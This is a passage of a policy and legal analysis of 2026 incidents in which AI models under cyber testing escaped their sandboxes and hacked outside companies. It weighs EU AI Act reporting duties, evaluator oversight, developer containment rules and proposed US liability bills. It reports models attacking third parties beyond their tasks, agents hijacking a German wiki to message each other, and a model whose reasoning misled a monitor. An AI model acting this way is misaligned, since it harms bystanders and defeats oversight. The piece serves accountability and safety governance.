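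Developers might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo written before the incidents, Matteo Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, which itself tests AI models, compares this exemption with the EU's chemicals law. That law distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions and with less than one tonne of a chemical a year, from research aimed at a product. Pistillo's nearest equivalents in AI are small experiments, such as training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. A cyber evaluation of a model intended for sale looks much more like product research, and a test network with an open internet connection hardly counts as controlled conditions.

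### Three kinds of test

#### An unreleased model

The hardest cases are Anthropic's internal research model and the OpenAI research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Neither model was for sale, and if their developers were only testing them, Article 2(8) appears to exclude what happened from the Act.

Pistillo offers a way around this. Article 2(8) applies only before a system is put into service, and the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Recital 97 adds that a developer's model counts as being on the market once the developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. So if a company's engineers already use an unreleased model to write code, the testing stage may be over. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, applied this question to Hugging Face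 and warned companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house.

The argument requires evidence, which outsiders mostly lack, that OpenAI or Anthropic used these models for ordinary work and that this use had a connection with the EU. Pistillo thinks giving EU-based staff access might be enough, but considers the question open. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that has read a stranger's personal information has affected that person's rights, so the developer might lose this exemption because of the incident.

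Another argument is that a developer that later puts the model on the market becomes responsible for reporting what the model did before release. Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development, and Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development or use. The Code also applies throughout a model's life, including before release. However, Article 2(8) weighs against this argument, and a recital cannot override it. The argument also creates a practical problem, because a developer has to report without undue delay but may not have decided by the day of the break-in whether to release the model. If it then shelved the model because of the attack, its case for not reporting would get stronger.

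#### A released model with its safeguards off

The exclusion stops applying once a model is on the market. Switching off the cyber safeguards doesn't obviously change that, because the model stays the same. A developer could argue that a serious incident involves an AI system, and that this system, the bare model plus the test software, was never on the market. That argument is weak because Article 55 attaches its duties to the model.

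Whether the test took place before or after the model's release matters more, and the developers have mostly not said. Anthropic's January case, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, appears to have been a test before release. Two identical break-ins by the same model, a week apart, could have different legal consequences if the model was released between them, and the affected company would have no way to tell whether its break-in came before or after the release.

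#### A test run by a contractor

Irregular is not a provider, because it did not develop the models or place them on the market. It might count as a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. But Article 55 puts no duty on deployers, and the Act covers a deployer outside the EU only if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

Hiring a contractor does not relieve the developer of its duty either, because the definition of a serious incident does not depend on who was running the model. It would also be hard to argue that a developer released a model by lending it to Irregular, since the developer was buying a test, not supplying a product to the European market. Using a contractor therefore does not change whether the Act applies to an unreleased model.

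How soon a developer learns of an incident depends heavily on the contractor. OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of their incidents from Irregular, in Google's case about two months after the break-ins. To help developers find out sooner, the Code requires signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear channel for reporting incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Irregular could have used such a channel, but the Code does not require it to.

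### Does the harm have to happen in Europe?

The definition of a serious incident has no geographical limit. Under Article 2, the Act applies based on where the provider offers its model, not where the model does damage. On the wording alone, a developer that sells a model in France would have to report it if the model wrecked a database in Canada.

Other parts of the Act are tied more closely to Europe. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", and a breach of EU law on fundamental rights can occur only where EU law applies. A developer could argue from this that it need not report an accident confined to another continent to the AI Office. The better reading is probably that it must, because a model that attacks a Canadian company could later attack a French one, and early warning is one purpose of incident reporting. The Commission has nonetheless asked OpenAI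 and Anthropic where their incidents affected the EU, so it evidently considers location relevant, perhaps only to how urgently it should act.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but that the Act may not require reports of future incidents.

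The Act's wording suggests that whether a break-in is reportable can depend on which model was running and what it found. The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and a research model that it kept internal. The attack also caused damage that Hugging Face had to repair. If a research model that is never released entered one small firm's system, read a few files and stopped, no released model would be involved and nobody could point to serious harm to property. If the files contained no personal information, no fundamental right would be at stake either. Several of the incidents in Irregular's networks were fairly close to this.

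The lawyers who dispute the Act's reach would deny that it covers even the Hugging Face case. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports their argument that the research exemption excludes all testing from the Act. That argument fails for a model already on the market, because the exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a model is placed there. It is defensible for the OpenAI research model, and no court has ruled on it.

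OpenAI did report the attack. Commission officials said at the end of July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to a news report carried by Euronext. If the Code's five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its models, a report was due by 25 July. OpenAI had at least spoken to the Commission by the 21st. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack did not reach their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. But OpenAI's decision to report to the Commission does not prove that it had to. It may have preferred filing an unnecessary report to arguing about Article 2(8) two weeks before the AI Office gained the power to fine it.

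### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much the duty leaves to the company's judgment. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to a Reuters story summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

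Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it. If OpenAI reported only after the researchers went public, it probably did not do so without undue delay. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The Next Web pointed out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for such a case.

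OpenAI filed no formal report on the May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry. On 11 September, independent researchers wrote that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any such attempt. The Commission said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

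If OpenAI's account is correct, the company probably had nothing to report, because an incident under the Act must have led to one of the listed harms. Even a failed attack would not qualify. This is a weakness in the definition, since a regulator can learn nearly as much about an AI agent from a failed attack as from a successful one. The definition also leaves the developer to decide whether an attack took place, using evidence that only the developer holds.

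Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. It also said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, which contradicts the Reuters account. That account is somewhat more convincing because it quotes a named official, but Euractiv published its claim later, after speaking to the Commission itself. If Reuters is right, OpenAI reported the wiki but not RubyGems, although neither had caused any confirmed harm. Reports under the Act are confidential, so the public cannot check whether one exists. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour more quickly.

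### What the AI Office has done

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. Models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this grace period does not cover models released in 2026.

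The Hugging Face attack and the known break-ins in Irregular's networks happened before the AI Office had these powers. A developer that still had not reported in August could be in breach from then on, if it had a duty to report.

The Commission took its first formal step within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She had told a panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models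 cannot break out of.

Virkkunen named no company, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the same day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found these insufficient. In November the Commission confirmed that it had asked both companies for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

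These requests avoid part of the dispute over testing. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because of the models they already sell, so the AI Office can ask how they manage the risks of their research models, whatever the status of those models. A company can be fined just for answering inaccurately. If the Commission tried to fine a developer for failing to report a break-in by an unreleased model, it would have to defend its reading of Article 2(8) in court. It had announced no such fine by early December, and it has said it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

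The AI Office also has few people to check what it receives. In July it had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team, and the Commission had asked for another 38 posts. In November a group of European organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every available power, including fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Act does not require an independent investigation after a serious incident, as GovAI notes, so the AI Office gets its root-cause analysis from the company whose model did the damage.

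## Who oversees the companies that test AI models?

No public authority oversaw Irregular's tests. In the summer of 2026, neither the United States nor Britain appears to have had a licence, an accreditation scheme or a mandatory security standard for companies that test AI models. Irregular had to obey general laws, but no official was responsible for inspecting its networks before the models started attacking targets inside them. The state and EU reporting laws place their duties on developers. Oversight of the tests was therefore left to private contracts and whatever checks Irregular and the developers chose to make.

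### Private contracts and voluntary checks

A contract can be as strict as a licence. For every test, a developer could withhold its model until it has proof that the network is closed. Irregular's contracts are not public, but the companies' later statements suggest that they relied mostly on trust. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, concedes that the company had largely depended on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had made security its priority in the spring and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran an automated review of a sample of the records afterwards.

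In August, Irregular promised a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and agreeing on it with the customer. The old process was therefore probably unclear, which fits the anonymous claim that the two sides had never fully agreed on procedures. The first known break-in happened in January, and nobody noticed the open connection until July.

Even a strict contract might have done little for the affected companies, which had no say in it. A developer that hires an evaluator has more reason to insist on quick results and secrecy for its unreleased model than to think about other companies' databases.

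Ordinary security certificates have a similar limit. METR (2026) says it holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines how a company has designed its data protection at a given date. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advises organisations to require Cyber Essentials, a basic British security certificate, throughout their supply chains. Both certificates are mainly about keeping intruders out, so an evaluator could hold both and still let a model attack somebody else. Irregular similarly wrote that few tools exist to protect third parties from an AI model attacking from the inside.

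Accreditation is more developed for penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, approves firms to test government systems under a scheme called CHECK. Penetration testers also normally work from written permission that names the systems in scope. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

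### One supplier for four competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google are competitors, but all four used the same evaluator, so a failure there could affect all of them at once. That is probably how several developers' models came to enter the same small business. Suppose that any evaluator has a 10 percent chance of leaving its networks open in a given year. If four developers use different evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, all four developers will be affected in one year out of 10,000. If they share an evaluator, all four will be affected in one year out of 10. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 a year in both cases, and sharing makes a year with no failures more likely (90 percent, against about 66 percent).

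Sharing an evaluator also had a benefit. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic and, according to OpenAI, mentioned related incidents at other labs. If the labs had used four separate evaluators, Anthropic's search of its own records might not have led anyone to the other cases.

The arrangement made Irregular the only company that could see all the cases, and it had commercial reasons to be discreet. Its customers were rivals, some of them had not yet gone public, and it presumably wanted to keep them all. An evaluator is also in an awkward position when it judges the models of companies that pay it. Irregular's view that the break-ins revealed nothing notable about any specific model suited its customers, and was more favorable to the model than Anthropic's own verdict on Mythos 5 a few weeks later. However, Irregular was writing mostly about a different incident,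 and may simply have believed what it wrote.

### How Irregular accounted for itself

On 7 August Martin asked Irregular whether any customers had been affected besides the three already known. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether "issues" meant faults in the networks or unannounced break-ins. Irregular didn't respond when asked whether it was looking for more incidents.

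Irregular had already notified Google by then, so it very probably knew the answer it declined to give. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and a company has reason to be careful during an investigation. But nobody else could give the public a full count, and no authority could require Irregular to provide one.

Irregular published its report a week later, on 14 August, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026). Irregular had disabled the affected exercise and reviewed the logs. It also promised more manual review of what models do, a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a check of fictional names before each run.

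Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who objected that outsiders could verify nothing in the report, told The Record that it contained "a lot of marketing spin". He noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the clash of company names: its staff had made an error, the real domain was little known, and new domains appear all the time. Woodward argued that only one of these can be the real cause, and that repeated checks would help only with the last. That is a little too strict, since staff can easily miss a little-known domain and a second check might catch it. But a second check that works like the first could miss it again, and Irregular did not describe a better one.

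Woodward also thought it potentially misleading for Irregular to stress that it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. Its customers were the AI developers, so the statement did not cover the companies whose systems the models had entered.

Two security executives were blunter. Zack Korman of the security company Embroidery called the report "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec responded to Irregular's complaint that monitoring tools can't tell a model's permitted attacks from forbidden ones by saying it seemed like a problem to solve "before offering your testing services". The monitoring problem is real, but testers can use a closed network without solving it.

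Irregular's leaders have since been somewhat more open. Its co-founder Omer Nevo admitted in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the company had more work to do, and said its focus was moving from what had happened to how the industry should prepare. Google's case was still secret then, so the public did not yet know everything that had happened. On 3 November the chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that Irregular had not configured the tests' isolation controls and had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. This is the plainest admission so far, and it puts more of the blame on Irregular than Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" did.

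#### The missing white paper

By early August Irregular was working on a white paper about how to run cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI had said it would take part. Irregular repeated the promise in its report and again to Calcalist, without giving a date. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December. (Irregular did release a position paper around the time of the Calcalist interview, but it dealt with the uneven abilities of AI models.)

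Irregular has said that the white paper will cover standards for internet access during pre-release tests, which is the most contested point. In early August, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and would not restore it without a new way to contain them. The white paper would have to explain when the added realism of internet access is worth the danger to outsiders, and who decides.

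### When the evaluator is a government body

AISI also had a containment failure, but it is a government body rather than a private contractor. Founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers and, through them, to Parliament. It does not appear to have needed an outside regulator's approval for its tests.

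AISI investigated itself first. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, a week after detecting the problem. Before publishing, AISI notified the software platform GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. Out-Law, a news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the British government.

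AISI's report is franker than Irregular's about bad decisions. AISI wrote that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. All its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, and its guidelines recommended fitting the sandbox to the test. So AISI knew how to limit a model's internet access but had decided not to in this case. A written standard would not have helped much unless someone outside the testing team had to approve the exception.

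AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to tighten internet access, monitor tests live and reassess its test design before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all three changes with the National Cyber Security Centre's support, and that most testing could resume. AISI called this the first phase of the work. The centre and AISI belong to the same government, so the centre's advice is technically useful but is not an independent verdict.

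UK AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and that the two were still settling the scope. As of early December, no such review appears to be public. On 23 October, UK AISI published its own study of why Mythos 5 misbehaved.

AISI is part of the government, but that did not make its tests safer. Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often there than models did at Irregular, though the set-ups were different. AISI disclosed much more than Irregular, which has still not published a total. A public body has less commercial reason to withhold information and can expect questions from Parliament.

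AISI is not a regulator and does not want to become one. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers but hopes to work out best practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI depends on developers for access to models with their filters off, which makes a tougher approach difficult. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

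#### Who checks the checkers?

METR has investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and it is due to review AISI. Its president also testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Independent review of these incidents is therefore concentrated in about as few organizations as the testing was.

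METR has also had security problems, though of a different kind. In March one of its researchers put a web application online with a bug that silently disabled the login. An attacker asked an AI agent running there for its access key, then used the key to run public models for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the models' developer had given it to METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work involves huge volumes of traffic and strange error messages. In May it found that another bug could have let outsiders see some sensitive output from AI models, but it believes no attacker did.

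METR published all this voluntarily, hired a security lead and added monitoring. It also wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own tests. It sent the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes after their feedback. That may well have been harmless, since the post described matters involving some of them. But METR needs the goodwill of the companies it investigates, and no public body checks its work.

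### The requirements that developers now set

Anthropic made the most concrete changes. After the incidents, it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows. The table compares these practices with the changes AISI announced for its own tests.

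| Control | What Anthropic asks of its partners | What AISI decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | No internet by default, and a check before every evaluation | Staff must justify internet access, and finer controls limit it |
| Stated scope | Every prompt sets out the targets, permitted actions and network limits | Designers assume that a model may exceed its task, and limit in advance how far it could go |
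| A solvable task | The partner confirms that a solution exists | Extra checks that the intended route works |
| Live monitoring | A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic | A monitor watches each evaluation as it runs |
| Conditions for stopping | The monitor alerts a person and ends any run that goes out of scope | The monitor can flag or block forbidden actions |
| Notice to affected companies | Not mentioned | Not among the promised changes, although AISI did contact those affected in July |

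Several of these requirements respond to what went wrong. Anthropic wants partners to have the model itself try to escape from the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access, and to have it stop and report if it succeeds. Prompts should give orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Irregular's tests used a description, which was false. The requirement for a solvable task matters because two of Anthropic's four incidents began after the model's target became unreachable.

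Some tests may still use the internet. For those, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. That makes monitoring very important. In Anthropic's September assessment, the company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. An evaluator that relied mainly on what a model writes about its actions could make the same mistake.

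The biggest omission from Anthropic's list is a requirement for partners to notify affected companies or anyone else outside the test. Anthropic did notify the companies its own models had entered. OpenAI announced on 4 August that it planned to review its third-party testing in the following weeks. Its list of topics includes "incident-notification", but OpenAI did not specify whether that means telling the developer, the victim or both. The other topics are how to identify riskier tests, agree on scope, handle requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results by early December.

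These are still private rules, which neither an affected company nor a regulator can enforce. Anthropic doesn't explain how it will check that partners comply, though it could presumably refuse to supply a model to one that doesn't. If each of the four developers writes its own version, an evaluator that works for all of them may follow the strictest, which would be a good outcome. But a developer in a hurry to release a model can waive its own rule.

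### Public guidance and the Illinois audits

Governments have mostly offered advice. On 12 November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests like these, including those run with reduced safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools or network access, giving it short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance isn't binding, but a court deciding whether an evaluator was careless could consider it.

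In early August, the White House finalised a framework for testing how well advanced AI models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers can choose whether to take part. If the framework leads to more cyber evaluations, it will matter more how securely evaluators run them.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who asked Anthropic in 2025 for evidence that its contractors' networks were closed might have found that nobody was checking, and that finding alone could have prevented the incidents.

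But the audits apply to developers, so an evaluator like Irregular would not be audited itself. The auditor might see Irregular's records only if the developer's contract allowed it. Irregular typically finishes a job in two or three days, so an auditor who comes once a year would be reading records of networks that may no longer exist. With no binding standard for containing a model under test, the auditor might also have little to measure against beyond the developer's own promises. The law does not apply to AISI because it is a foreign government body.

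### Would binding standards reduce independent testing?

The case for a binding standard is that private arrangements failed at something easy. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Four of the world's richest technology companies used the same evaluator, and none discovered in time that the evaluator's network was open. The people who bore the risk had no way to demand better safeguards. Such conditions usually justify a safety rule, and this one would cost little to follow.

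Others worry that rules would leave fewer independent testers. Few organisations can do this work, and some are small nonprofits. A large contractor can afford lawyers and annual inspections more easily than a university group can. Evaluators also need access to models more than developers need outside evaluators, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings might use a missing certificate as an excuse to shut it out. Strict rules against internet access could also make tests less realistic, which might make a model look safer than it is.

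Standards can also go out of date. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that an evaluator could follow every existing best practice and still probably need new ones. AISI's experience supports this, because a risk it had considered acceptable for earlier models was no longer acceptable by July.

These objections are much stronger against requiring a licence to test AI models than against requiring a short list of precautions. Any group that can run a hacking test on a frontier model can also check whether its machines can reach the internet. METR's experience suggests that small evaluators need to spend more on security whatever the law requires, because criminals already see them as a way to get at the models. A recognised standard might also help small evaluators, since developers would have less reason to refuse them access on security grounds.

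A rule that applied only to contractors would be a mistake, though, because developers could avoid it by testing their models themselves. OpenAI was doing its own testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face, the most serious of the summer's incidents. The danger comes from running a hacking-capable model with its safeguards off, so the same precautions make sense whether a contractor, a government institute or the developer runs the test.

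## What would the proposed laws change?

None of the three main AI bills in Congress would clearly have required anyone to approve Irregular's tests in advance. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, could make it much easier for an affected company to recover its losses from the developer. A separate Senate bill would make it a crime for a developer to fail to put reasonable safeguards on a model capable of hacking. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and President Trump has said he opposes robust regulation.

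### Three bills on frontier AI

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would arrange evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and what a developer needs before releasing it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organisations to examine models. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to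 test each model before the company deployed it, even internally. The model would have to meet government standards.

| Question about Irregular's tests | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the test have needed approval? | Probably not, unless lending a model to a contractor counts as deployment | No, approval is for release | Probably not |
| Would anyone have had to report it? | The developer, if the break-in was serious enough | Unclear | The developer, if the break-in was serious enough |
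| Who would owe the affected company compensation? | The developer | Apparently whoever owes it now | Apparently whoever owes it now |
| Would the evaluator be covered? | Not directly | Perhaps, if it became a verification organisation | Perhaps, if it became a verification organisation |

An approval system could lead to more tests like Irregular's. To get approval under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to show what its model can do, and the usual way to measure hacking ability is a cyber evaluation with the model's safeguards off. More of these tests could lead to more containment failures unless the regulator also set rules for containing the model.

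The SAFE AI Act would move some of this work from contractors to government staff, though the AI Security Institute's tests in July give reason not to expect too much from that change. A more promising part of the bill, according to Hashim and colleagues, could let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI might use that power to insist that somebody watch a hacking test while it runs, which nobody did when Anthropic's models spent up to 34 hours on an exercise.

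#### Reporting

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists incident reporting among the SAFE AI Act's requirements, with civil penalties for violations. In it, Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Whether the reporting duty would cover break-ins like the summer's depends on how the final bill defines an incident, but leaving them out would miss one of the problems she wants to solve.

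The FRONTIER Act grew out of a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. California's law counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. Without that condition, a developer might have had to report Irregular's tests, although it could argue that a model on a badly configured network was never out of control. The draft also left out models that deceive their developers, a category in California's law that offers the best argument that the law covered the attack on Hugging Face.

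The July version of the FRONTIER Act brought back a high threshold for the risks it addressed. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill, obtained by Politico, in which Anthropic proposed similar figures as the threshold for blocking a model. Nothing that happened in Irregular's networks came close to this threshold, though it may be a reasonable test for keeping a product off the market.

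#### Evaluators

The bills that rely on verification organisations could be used to regulate companies like Irregular, because the regulator could refuse to recognise an organisation that did not isolate its test networks. But a developer could presumably still hire an unrecognised contractor for private tests, which is the kind of work Irregular did for the four developers.

Such a system would also take time to build. When the July version of the FRONTIER Act proposed a private market for checking developers' safety work, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that the market would take years to set up. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. ARI objected that the states would lose their powers at once, long before the federal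 replacement was ready. The December version avoids this problem because it leaves stronger state laws in place.

In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so it falls short of what the groups called a minimum.

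### Who pays for an unintended action?

For an affected company, the most important part of the SAFE AI Act is its liability rule. Hashim and colleagues call the rule ambitious and say it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked would benefit from having one obvious defendant. Anthropic built the model, so it would owe the compensation, and the company would not have to find out what Anthropic and Irregular had each assumed about the network. Any dispute over Irregular's share would be between Anthropic and Irregular. This assumes that the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. If the company still had to prove carelessness, the rule would add little to negligence law, under which the company already has a good case.

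Such a rule would also protect victims when an evaluator runs out of money. In states that limit each defendant's liability to its share of the blame, the victim now bears whatever the evaluator cannot pay. If federal law made the developer liable for the whole loss, the victim would recover all of it in any state.

#### Unintended by whom?

The word "unintended" could have several meanings, and they lead to very different results.

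| What "unintended" might mean | Opus 4.7 attacks the company with the matching name | Mythos 5's package runs on 15 outside systems | A criminal orders a released model to rob a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer did not want the action | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| No person directed the action | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The action went beyond the model's instructions | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not covered |

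If a developer is liable whenever its model is used in a way the developer did not want, it is liable for every crime that anyone commits with the model. That would include the Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Some people would welcome that result, but it covers far more than models that act on their own.

A definition based on instructions has the opposite fault. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on targets, so the company could argue that Opus 4.7 had followed its instructions, but against the wrong business. This defence would work better the vaguer the prompt was, which would give developers a reason to write vague prompts.

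Asking whether a person directed the action fits the 2026 incidents best, because nobody chose the affected companies or approved the attacks on them. Courts would still face borderline cases, such as a user who tells an agent to get some data "whatever it takes" and does not ask how. Defining an unintended action as one that the developer did not foresee would be a mistake. Every large developer has known since July that its models might attack outsiders during a test, so accidents would stop counting as unintended as they became more common.

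#### What is an action against a third party?

Some of the incidents had no clear target. Mythos 5 did not aim its package at any of the 15 systems that ran it. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets but entered only one company's systems. A broad definition of "third party" would include the owners of all those targets, but nearly all of them lost nothing and would have nothing to claim.

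The kind of loss matters more than the number of victims. Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which may include the cost of investigating a break-in. If the SAFE AI Act made developers pay those costs, a company whose records a model had only read could recover what it spent on investigators and lawyers. The same company might receive very little, even if it won its case, if the Act left those costs to state law. For the victims of Irregular's tests, recovering these costs could matter more than not having to prove fault, since there is already good evidence of carelessness.

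A rule that makes developers liable for whatever their models do, no matter who runs them, would make Anthropic pay for Mythos 5's behaviour in the AI Security Institute's tests, even though the institute chose to open the internet connection. That seems harsh, although Anthropic did train the model and agree to supply it. Developers would probably respond by demanding proof of containment before lending a model to anyone, which would be useful, or by unhelpfully lending models to fewer outsiders. The rule would work better if it let a developer recover its costs from a careless evaluator.

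The sponsors said in November that they were still seeking comments on the text, so these points may change before they introduce a bill.

### Making it a crime

By 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, were promoting the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking law. The bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

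The bill sets different liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could prosecute.

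This would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting a developer, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that it intended the access. Anthropic knew its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The outcome of a trial would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Anthropic would argue that it had relied on a closed network, and the prosecution would respond that it had never checked whether the network was closed.

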